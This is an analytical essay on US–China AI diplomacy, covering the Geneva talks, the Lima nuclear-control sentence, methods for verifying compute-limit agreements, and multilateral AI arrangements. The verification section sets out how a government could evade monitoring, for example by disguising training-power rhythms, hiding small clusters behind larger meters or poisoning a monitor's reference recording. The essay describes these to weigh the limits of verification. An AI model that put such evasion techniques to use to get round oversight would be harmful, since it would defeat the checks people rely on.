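The Shanghai statement of July 2025 again called for red lines, and also for research on systems that are safe by design, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. The London declaration of 2026 focused on a nearer danger, warning that within a year people with little technical skill would have some of the cyberattack abilities of a state, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

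Gardels, who advises the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, compares the group to the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists discussed nuclear weapons from 1957. The statements are evidence that people outside the West also worry about losing control of AI. But researchers who attend such meetings are likely to be worried already, and none of them could make commitments on behalf of a government.

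### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. The American readout described talks to "address the risks of advanced AI systems", and the Carnegie Endowment noted at the time that the Chinese text was vaguer. The Biden administration had also wanted to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. It did not get formal talks on that, only a promise that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, would keep discussing it with China's foreign minister, Wang Yi (Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*).

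The delegations met only once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The Americans "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024). In its readout, translated by Geopolitechs, China called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance and protested against American restrictions. The two sides agreed on little more than that AI brings both opportunities and risks.

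Many accounts blame the choice of delegates. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted the chip controls lifted. The contrast looks less sharp in the official lists of delegates. The head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led a delegation that included people from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. Two policy officials, one from the White House and one from the State Department, led the American side. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry, so the talks were poorly suited to settling anything about weapons.

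So the two delegations probably differed more in their instructions than in their expertise. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who calls the meeting "shambolic", thinks diplomats failed to align the two agendas in advance. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, thinks the Chinese came to ask for technology and would have done so under any agenda. Better preparation would help if Hass is right, but if McGuire is right, it would not have settled the disagreement.

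### The Lima sentence

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The English version in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) uses the same words. Both texts add that the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

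Neither text explains what counts as human control. Suppose that software detects an incoming attack, chooses the targets for a reply and gives a president five minutes to approve it. A human would still have made the decision, so either government could claim to have kept its word. The American glossary from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has a stricter definition of "meaningful human control", under which people must make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an action is lawful, and use a weapon that has been properly designed and tested. The Lima texts also leave out AI in early warning and communications. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua thinks that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and that the two governments should go through those systems step by step to find red lines both can accept.

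The sentence has no legal force, and there is no way to verify compliance with it. It still took more than a year to negotiate, according to Sullivan (2026) in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. He writes that China is wary of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Beijing had to disagree openly with Russia, a partner that had opposed similar language in international bodies.

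That small diplomatic sacrifice is almost the only thing that makes the Lima promise a signal. Lawfare points out that the United States had already promised on its own to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions, so it gave up nothing new. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) adds that neither side's restraint depended on the other's. The promise therefore needed very little trust, like the climate pledges of 2014. For the same reason, it revealed little about intentions, since even an exploitative state doesn't want software to start a nuclear war. McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the nuclear case is probably "a class of one", because he can think of no other military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up.

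### Two years without official talks

Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that they took a far more hands-off view of AI and "didn't seem particularly interested". Many people in Washington saw AI as a winner-takes-all race, so talks with China looked like a delay. These attitudes explain the lack of further talks in 2025 better than in 2024, because Biden's government had not held a second round in the eight months between Geneva and Trump taking office.

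The Geneva talks had given neither side much reason to meet again soon. Beijing wanted to discuss chip controls, and Washington refused to trade chips for promises on safety. Sullivan also thinks that Xi and Wang took the dangers seriously but saw the talks as a longer-term process. Chinese companies were focusing on practical uses of AI, and some Chinese experts doubted that anyone would soon build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Lu Chuanying, a member of the Tsinghua team, said in January 2025 that current methods would not produce it. Daniel Remler, who was in Geneva for the State Department, doubts that China was so uninterested. He points out that Chinese engineers follow American AI closely and complain that they lack the chips to keep up.

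After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, both governments said they would pursue cooperation on AI, but no talks followed. Early in 2026, Chinese experts began to ask for talks publicly. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official dialogue, and in Munich in February, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

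On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos, a model able to find flaws in software, to the public. It gave access to selected organisations, none of them Chinese, so that they could repair their systems, and it turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. The same month, the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale. These events did not improve trust, but alarm over Mythos did more to restart talks than two years of appeals from experts had. Within weeks, officials from both countries were quietly discussing an emergency channel, ahead of Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

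### Where unofficial ideas reached official texts

The best evidence of influence would be an idea that appeared first in unofficial talks, was new to at least one government, and later appeared in an official text. The closest example is from Lima, where the two presidents endorsed the principle in November 2024 that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, which the organisers wrote for Brookings that spring, had already reported that both teams agreed on this principle. Kahl has said that his group is proud of it.

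The dates weaken the case that the dialogue led to the Lima sentence. If the negotiation took more than a year, officials had begun it by November 2023, months before Brookings published anything about the shared understanding. The principle was American policy by then, and Kahl had come to the dialogue from the Pentagon, so the experts may have taken the idea from government. The dialogue could still have helped on the Chinese side. Its teams tried out scenarios about AI and nuclear weapons early on, and Schneider was surprised at how freely they could discuss them. People in Beijing may have been less suspicious of the sentence because Chinese experts had already debated it thoroughly. This is plausible, but only someone who saw the Chinese deliberations could confirm it. The dates also rule out the Geneva talks as the origin of the Lima sentence, although AI Safety in China says the talks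 produced it.

The evidence that Track II talks helped put AI on the agenda at Woodside is one participant's account. An unnamed member of the group that met in Thailand told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been on the presidents' list in 2023 without such talks, because officials first had to get comfortable with the subject. He may be right, but ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, and by late 2023 few leaders needed experts to tell them that AI was important. There is even less evidence for Geneva. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says that the Brookings–Tsinghua talks "helped lay the groundwork" for the Geneva meeting, but doesn't say how. The delegations arrived with very different ideas of what they were there to discuss, which makes the claim harder to believe.

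In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. But two months later, the Chinese delegation in Geneva treated loss of control as a theoretical problem. Different officials may have written the delegation's instructions.

The seismic stations of 1986 were based on ready-made plans. The AI experts' closest equivalent is their work on weapons testing and accident investigation, none of which appears in the texts from Geneva or Lima.

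### What a rival might gain from talking

Critics in Washington worry that talks help China catch up. McGuire argues that Beijing sees them as a way to get technology, and he takes the complaints in Geneva about chips as proof. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that an AI channel would probably lead to theft of intellectual property. Talks can also improve a government's image even if it changes nothing. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that China joins international discussions on AI partly for insight and influence, and partly to look like a responsible power. Chinese officials, for their part, naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap, according to Sullivan.

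The events of 2024 support the critics' view of what China wanted more than their view of what it gained. The Chinese delegation asked for relief from chip controls and didn't get it. Xi complained about the controls again in Lima, while Biden's team was advising its successors to keep them (The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI*). Washington obtained the sentence on nuclear weapons without easing the controls.

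The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumes that someone at every meeting has the job of collecting information on the Americans. He doesn't mind, because the Americans come to explain why unsafe weapons are dangerous to their owners, and a report to Chinese intelligence gets that message to Beijing faster. His reasoning works well for accident investigations and the ways AI systems fail, which each side should want the other to understand, but less well for tests of AI models' dangerous skills. Singer would let the two governments compare how they organise teams that try to make a model misbehave, but not share the prompts that extract sensitive data or the specialist biology used in some tests. He wants AI companies to help decide what can be shared, though he warns that they have interests of their own.

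## 2023 to 2026: ways to check an AI agreement without relying on trust

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train AI models above a certain size. Inspectors would have to find out where each country keeps its large stocks of AI chips, what those chips are used for, and whether anyone has hidden others. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, surveyed ways to do this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They assume that a cheating government would be willing to spend billions of dollars. They conclude that verification is probably feasible but that most of the methods need years of development. Until those methods are ready, they say, inspectors would need a lot of physical access to make up for the missing technology.

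### Counting and locating chips

The simplest method is a registry in which each government lists the AI chips on its territory, who owns them and where they are. Inspectors visit the listed data centres, check that a random sample of the chips is there, and install cameras so that nobody can move the rest unnoticed. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares this with inspections under the START treaty on nuclear weapons and says the method could begin almost immediately.

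New chips are fairly easy to follow, because fewer than 20 factories make them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes giving each advanced chip a unique number and recording every holder from the factory onwards. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control.

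Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think that researchers could trace much of the rest, but that around a million might remain untraced.

A chip can also help to show where it is. A server in a known place sends it a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server, and using several servers can narrow down the area. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds this the most practical kind of location check if inspectors follow up suspicious cases. It also warns that people have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. One is accuracy, which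 CSET puts at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia isn't in Shanghai, but not to identify which building an inspector should visit.

A cheat could also extract the secret key that a chip uses to prove its identity, and use it to pass off a different machine as that chip. Nvidia's H100 chips have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt it would withstand an attack by a major government.

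American export controls have advanced chip tracking faster than any plan for a treaty has. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips to use its free tracking tool. Nvidia has not said when this will start. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to track their chips through inspections, company statements or timed signals. The American chipmakers' trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia, a member, privately told one of the bill's sponsors that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

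### Looking for hidden data centres

Satellite images can reveal large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or chillers that are unusually large for such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its satellite images but missed all four of the smaller ones. Nobody had tried to disguise those buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government disguised it.

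Electricity records can reveal smaller sites, because AI chips run day and night while most businesses use much less power after closing time. Utilities already use these records to look for hidden loads. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. The local utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and reduced the theft by over 80%.

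Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that the same approach could find a cluster of just 16 H100s on its own meter, because the cluster uses as much electricity as about 20 American homes. The operator could best hide the cluster by putting it behind the meter of a factory or office block that uses at least five times as much. Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the meters. That is reasonable when a government is looking for a secretive company, but a government that was itself hiding chips could alter the readings.

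### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, the operator can give them records of what ran on each one. For a training run, these would include saved copies of the model at different stages. Inspectors repeat the computation between a few pairs of consecutive copies and check whether they get the same result. They then add up the chip-hours the records account for and work out whether enough are left over for a forbidden run. Mauricio Baker and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an operator might design data or code to pass this check while hiding something else, and that nobody has a reliable test for that yet. Belfield describes a lighter check, in which auditors send puzzles to random chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with undeclared work.

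A data centre's power use can help show whether it is training a large model, without relying on the operator's records. Chips that train a large model together compute for a moment, pause to exchange results and start again, so power use rises and falls about once a second. Chips that answer users' questions have no regular rhythm like this. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program to follow this rhythm and tested it on simulated data. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of eight disguises worked, which was to vary the amount of work in each cycle a great deal, and the program still caught at least 87% of those runs over a full day. Small test models trained with this disguise needed 93 to 267% more computation to learn as much.

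Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a related method on a real chip. A sensor around the power cable recorded the current during permitted work, and the monitor raised an alarm when later readings didn't match that pattern. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day's test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. This is good evidence that hidden training leaves a detectable signal in the current, but the test used one chip and a tiny model, and nobody tuned the hidden training to fool the monitor. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) addresses the accounting problem instead, by calculating the most computation an operator could have hidden for a given power reading.

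Other devices would sit on the data cables. A network tap copies the data that chips send each other, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a design for one. A simpler device would slow the traffic down. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. The chips could still send text to users but couldn't efficiently help train a large model.

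Sometimes inspectors would need to test the model itself for dangerous skills. Some chips can already run software in a sealed mode called confidential computing. Both sides agree on the code and see the result, but the inspectors don't see the model and the operator doesn't see the test questions. A stronger version would put a separate security processor beside each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it.

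### Interviews and whistleblowers

A secret training project needs engineers, electricians and repair technicians, and any of them might reveal it. Inspectors could interview staff separately and look for contradictions, and an agreement could oblige governments to protect people who report violations. Baker and colleagues think these methods need the least preparation, but they can't say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a hidden data centre would be taking an enormous risk, even if the agreement promised protection. A secret project might also involve only a few people. Parshall estimates that one or two technicians could maintain 130 hidden clusters of 16 chips if the sites were close together, though others would have to install the power and internet connections.

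### How many hidden chips would matter

Suppose country B has declared a data centre with 100,000 H100s, which it says only answer users' questions, and has agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations. Parshall takes an H100 to do at most 1,979 trillion operations a second and to manage 40% of that in practice. In 740 days, one chip could therefore do

1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 740 × 86,400 ≈ 5.1 × 10²² operations,

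so 10²⁷ operations would take about 19,800 chips. The calculation uses two years because a longer run would probably be a waste. Someone who started later with better chips and methods would overtake it, even if an agreement had slowed progress. The table gives the same calculation for lower limits.

| Limit on training (operations) | H100s needed for two years | Electricity, with cooling | Share of B's declared chips |
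|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 19,800 | 32 megawatts | 20% |
| 10²⁶ | 1,980 | 3.2 megawatts | 2% |
| 10²⁵ | 198 | 0.3 megawatts | 0.2% |

B could cheat inside its declared data centre. To rule this out at the highest limit, inspectors would have to account for at least 80% of the chips' working time, which seems achievable. At the lowest limit they would have to account for 99.8%, and no method tested so far comes close.

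B could also use undeclared chips. Satellites could see a hidden site with 19,800 of them unless B disguised it well. In the United States, only about fifty industrial sites, such as steel mills and refineries, use enough electricity to mask it. But if about a million chips worldwide have no known owner, B would need to obtain only about one in fifty of them.

B might instead spread the work over many small sites, each training its own copy of the model and periodically exchanging results with the others. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 131 sites with 16 chips each, and Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American businesses could hide such a site. If inspectors visit a fraction f of these businesses at random, they miss every hidden site with probability (1 − f)¹³¹. That probability falls to 5% when f is 2.3%, which takes about 2,650 visits a year for two years. The American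 workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. For a run of 10²⁵ operations, B would need only 13 sites, and inspectors would need about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance of finding one.

### Why a fixed limit weakens every year

A limit on training operations only indirectly limits what a model can do, which is what governments worry about. As training methods improve, developers get the same abilities from fewer operations. Parshall puts the current rate of improvement at threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁶ in two years. B could then train it on 2,200 chips using 3.5 megawatts, too little for satellites to find reliably. If methods improved sixfold a year, 550 chips would be enough. Either run would be well below the agreed limit, so B would not have to cheat.

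Governments could lower the limit each year. The four proposals with strict limits that Koopmanschap and Barten compare already range from 10²⁷ operations down to 10²⁴. But each reduction subjects more companies and universities to the rules and makes violations easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Tracking chips from the factory is more reliable at lower limits, because inspectors follow every chip, no matter how few a violation requires. This is a good reason to start a chip registry early, while training a dangerous model still takes thousands of chips.

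Governments could also restrict research into better training methods. Parshall borrows an assumption that progress would then slow to 50% a year. At that rate, B would still need about 8,800 chips after two years. But such a restriction would be very hard to check, since developing a new idea may take only a few people and a small experiment.

Training a model across many sites is also getting easier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research in which the connections between chips needed about a hundredth of the usual capacity, and warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade. Belfield, whose proposals all depend on controlling chips, concedes that big advances in algorithms or in training across sites would greatly weaken the case for them.

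### What exists and what is still on paper

| Method | Built or tested | Only proposed | Estimated development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and inspections | Ordinary inspection techniques | A registry that rival governments share | Under a year |
| Location checks | Nvidia's tool, on 100,000 chips | Chips that a government can't tamper with | At least two years |
| Security processors beside chips | Nothing yet at scale | Sealed add-ons for existing chips | One to two years, then a year to produce and fit them |
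| Power sensors | A test on one chip and simulations of a data centre | Sealed sensors in working data centres | None given |
| Repeating parts of training runs | Early methods | A data centre that both sides trust | A few years |

Scher and Thiergart made the first three estimates in 2024. The last comes from *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which predicts that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It rates verification as much less likely for weapons that carry their own AI, because armed forces are unlikely to let a rival examine them.

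An agreement would also need inspectors. AMC Insights (2026) notes that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The inspectors' methods would go out of date quickly. Chemical inspectors still largely use procedures from 1997, but AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months.

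### What verification cannot replace

Even if all these methods worked, rivals would still have to trust the equipment. Kimpson showed how easily a cheat could corrupt a monitor that learns what permitted work looks like. When a half-hour reference recording included about 90 seconds of training, the monitor no longer detected a hidden run that shared the chip with permitted work. It still caught ordinary training and raised no false alarms, so it would have appeared to work in a routine test.

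Each government would also suspect the other of building a back door into any device it supplied. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, decades of American and Russian arms control never produced a chip design that both sides trusted. The location checks now under development have the same problem. CSET recommends that an organisation certified by the US Commerce Department run them, which makes sense for export controls but would not reassure Beijing.

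Even good inspections leave doubt, and how much depends on what each government believed beforehand. Suppose Washington thinks there is an 80% chance that Beijing is running a secret project, and inspectors who would have a 95% chance of finding one look for two years and find nothing. Washington should then lower its estimate to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.20), or about 17%. If the inspectors would miss a hidden cluster on half their visits to the right building, the same number of visits would lower the estimate only to just under 50%. A government that started at 20% would end up at about 1% after the better inspections and 5% after the worse ones. Verification therefore works best between governments that already trust each other somewhat, although they need it less.

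Inspections also require a government to let its rival in, and what inspectors learn may help that rival in other ways. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that inspectors continuously check declared chips and switch off any whose use they cannot verify. A government that accepted this would have to trust inspectors not to find excuses to shut down its ordinary AI services. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any shutdown.

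The governments would also have to agree on what happens after a violation. In the rule that Parshall uses, a government cheats if its chance of getting caught is below

gain / (gain + penalty).

A 50% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating if the gain from cheating equals the penalty, but inspectors need a 90% chance if the gain is nine times the penalty. If nobody will impose a penalty, even perfect detection won't deter cheating. The United States and China can't easily punish each other without hurting themselves, and a government that expected its secret model to give it a decisive advantage might not fear punishment.

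The evidence will often be ambiguous. A government may refuse to let inspectors into a building, and Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat such a refusal as a sign of guilt, as nuclear inspectors do. Without that rule, a government could hide a violation by refusing inspection. But a government may also keep inspectors out for other reasons, as Iraq did before 2003.

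## 2023 to 2026: agreements that include other governments

The United States and China would each suspect inspectors or equipment that the other supplied, but they might accept them from a third country. Some other countries also make the chips that an agreement would have to count. Since 2023, governments have signed or founded several wider arrangements on AI, but the only ones that both the United States and China have joined require almost nothing of them.

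### The AI summits

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together. The United States and China both signed. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

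In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI from China, promised to set levels of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model. Anyone can check whether a company has published these levels, but not whether it would stop at them. China did not sign the ministers' statement from Seoul. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the main statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned there against paralysing AI with regulation (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The United States and China both signed a declaration in New Delhi a year later, but everything in it was voluntary.

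Governments gave up nothing by signing these texts, so the signatures are weak evidence of their intentions. The Bletchley summit's more useful product was probably the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio. Participants in a Brookings discussion in July 2026 noted that the report's categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). If American and Chinese officials track the same kinds of harm, each side will at least understand what the other is reporting.

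### The network of testing institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, around the time of the Bletchley summit. In November 2024 they formed a network of such bodies with Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union. China is not a member. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have tested the same models together, partly to learn why different testers get different scores. Governments that can't reproduce each other's results will find it hard to agree on whether a model is dangerous.

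The American institute has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Tanner and colleagues report. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests and tools. If the two systems develop separately, a clean result in one may carry little weight in the other. Singapore could help to connect them because it belongs to the network, has good relations with Beijing, and in 2025 brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research.

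### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, who include Americans and Chinese, summarise the evidence once a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets all 193 member states discuss it. The United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing the panel's members, but it sent a White House adviser to the first dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The adviser spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

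Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, who chair the panel, made no policy recommendations in its first report because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This makes the report easier for both powers to accept, but it leaves the decisions to the dialogue, which has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. In the consultations before Geneva, governments' top priority for the dialogue was help with building their own AI capacity, while most outside groups put safety first.

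### Shanghai and Pax Silica

China has mainly offered other governments help with building AI capacity. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). A council makes decisions and can admit non-members as observers, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

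Xi presented WAICO as China's response to the Global South, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the same conference that every nation needs "a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). The founding agreement commits members to AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. Speakers in the Brookings discussion found no clear commitments in the agreement, noted that no Western country had joined WAICO, and thought China helped other countries more by publishing open models.

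The United States leads its own group, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. By the end of June 2026 it had 24 signatories, including the Netherlands, Germany and the European Union, and Taiwan had endorsed its principles separately. A Chinese research institute quoted in *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes WAICO as inclusive and the American-led groups as following a diverging path built on export controls and exclusive blocs. Some of the Brookings participants feared that WAICO and Pax Silica would together encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two camps.

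The camps are still loose, since Kazakhstan has joined both. Under Pax Silica, the State Department plans a system for recording where shipments of chips and critical minerals come from, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. The system could grow into a chip registry, which an AI agreement would need, but China is unlikely to trust one that the State Department runs.

### Paris, Bridgetown and Manchester

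On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first signatories were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and ten companies (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). A day later the Dutch government's list also included Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not join, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

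The developers promised to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. They will disclose known risks and support outside testing where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Signatories will publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels. Outsiders can check whether the results and channels appear, but they would need access to a company's systems to know whether its shutdown methods work.

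The French group CeSIA complained that the Call is too weak, and it contains no shared limits on risk. The signatories agreed to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents. The French and Dutch versions list verification among the urgent tasks, but the Canadian version, which may be an earlier draft, doesn't.

The Call still covers more of the industry than its list of governments suggests, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it even though the US government did not. No Chinese company signed, so the Chinese government could easily regard it as a Western project.

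Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested that governments start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common ways to evaluate and verify the risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

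He had already said in September that isolated, unverifiable pauses would not solve the problem, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

Britain's plan has a better chance of bringing both powers into the talks, because both belong to the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted the group to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its four parts: humans would be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers would report risks and incidents, independent experts would check their work, and AI would serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI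 Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. The MP Liam Byrne replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A company that invites outside evaluators may still not let them publish what they find.

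Washington could also block the plan. In September a White House official said the United States would ask G20 members not to create any new institutions for governing AI, while Canada signalled that it wanted more attention to safety. The G20 can't compel anyone, but Stan points out that national regulators treat its language as a reference. A compact that relied on existing institutes for the checking might avoid the American objection. The timetable is also tight, according to ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico.

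| Arrangement | United States | China | Main promise | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Signed | Signed | Study the risks together | Almost nothing |
| Network of testing institutes (2024) | Member | Not a member | Compare ways of testing models | Joint tests, when published |
| UN panel and dialogue (2026) | Takes part, but voted against the panel | Takes part | Share evidence and discuss it | Yearly reports |
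| WAICO (2026) | Not a member | Founder | Cooperate on development and rules | Very little so far |
| Paris Call (2026) | Did not sign | Did not sign | Shutdown mechanisms, published tests, shared warnings | Whether results appear |
| Manchester Compact (planned for 2027) | Undecided | Undecided | Human control and independent checks | Depends on the standards |

### What other countries can offer

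Neutral countries already host the unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua, and Geneva hosted both the official talks of 2024 and the UN dialogue. A country that offers to test models also needs technical expertise and the trust of both sides. Britain has one of the strongest testing institutes and has offered its expertise to other governments. Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). But Britain shares intelligence closely with the United States, so Beijing might assume that anything British testers learned about a Chinese model would reach Washington. Singapore or Switzerland would probably win China's trust more easily, though they would need more testers.

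Chip-producing states could supply figures so that the United States and China don't have to rely on each other's word. An Nvidia H200 contains six stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron reported that they had sold Nvidia 600,000 stacks for H200s, Nvidia could have made at most 100,000 H200s from them. China would learn something useful about American compute, but the United States would learn less about Chinese compute because it already bans sales of this memory to China.

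A coalition could also make cheating less attractive. In the earlier example, an exploitative state that had found other suppliers still got 1.5 by cheating and 1 by cooperating. Suppose the European Union, Japan, Canada and Britain would also respond to cheating by closing their markets to its AI products, reducing its payoff by 0.6. Cheating would then yield only 0.9, so the state would cooperate.

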